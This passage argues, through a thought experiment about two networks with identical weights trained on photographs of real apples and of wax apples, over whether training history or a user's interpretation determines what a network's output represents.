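Dependence on history is harder to deal with. Two networks could start with the same layout and the same random weights. One learns from photographs of fruit, including apples. The other learns from photographs of the same scenes with wax copies in place of the apples, and these photographs match the first set pixel for pixel. If the rest of the training is also the same, the networks end up with identical weights, and any photograph produces identical activations in both.

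Suppose two networks have identical weights, but one was trained on photographs of apples and the other on photographs of wax apples. If training history determines what an output stands for, the same output stands for apples in the first network and for wax apples in the second. When both give that output for a photograph of a real apple, only the first is right. Both would be right if the output meant only "looks like an apple", but then neither network would ever know that something is an apple.

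Suppose a researcher examines one unit that is active for apples and wax copies and inactive for pears, using equal numbers of all three. The unit carries 0.92 bits about whether the object looks like an apple, but only 0.25 bits about whether it is a real apple and 0.25 bits about whether it is a wax one. These figures are the same in both networks, so they can't show which of the two the unit stands for. If the researcher tests only real apples and pears, the unit carries a full bit about whether the object is a real apple, because the photographs no longer include wax copies. The surroundings affect the measurement through the researcher's choice of pictures.

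Internal tests can still show that the unit responds differently to apple-like things and pears, that a linear probe can detect the difference, and that setting the unit to its value for a pear changes the label. These results are enough to identify the same unit as a carrier in both networks. The tests also show that neither network can use this unit to tell real apples from wax ones, whatever it was trained on. They can't show whether the unit carries knowledge of apples or of wax apples, or which of a network's answers are mistakes. Settling those questions requires knowing what was in front of the camera during training, or who uses the answers and for what.

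A network's training history and its user's interpretation can conflict as evidence of what its output means. Suppose a fruit packer buys the network trained on wax copies and uses its output to decide what goes into the apple crates. The network is wrong about every real apple it accepts if we judge it by its training history, but right nearly every time if we judge it by what the packer takes the output to mean. An account based on history could allow the meaning to change after the network has been used in the packing shed for long enough, but it would have to specify how long, and none of the network's weights would change at that point.
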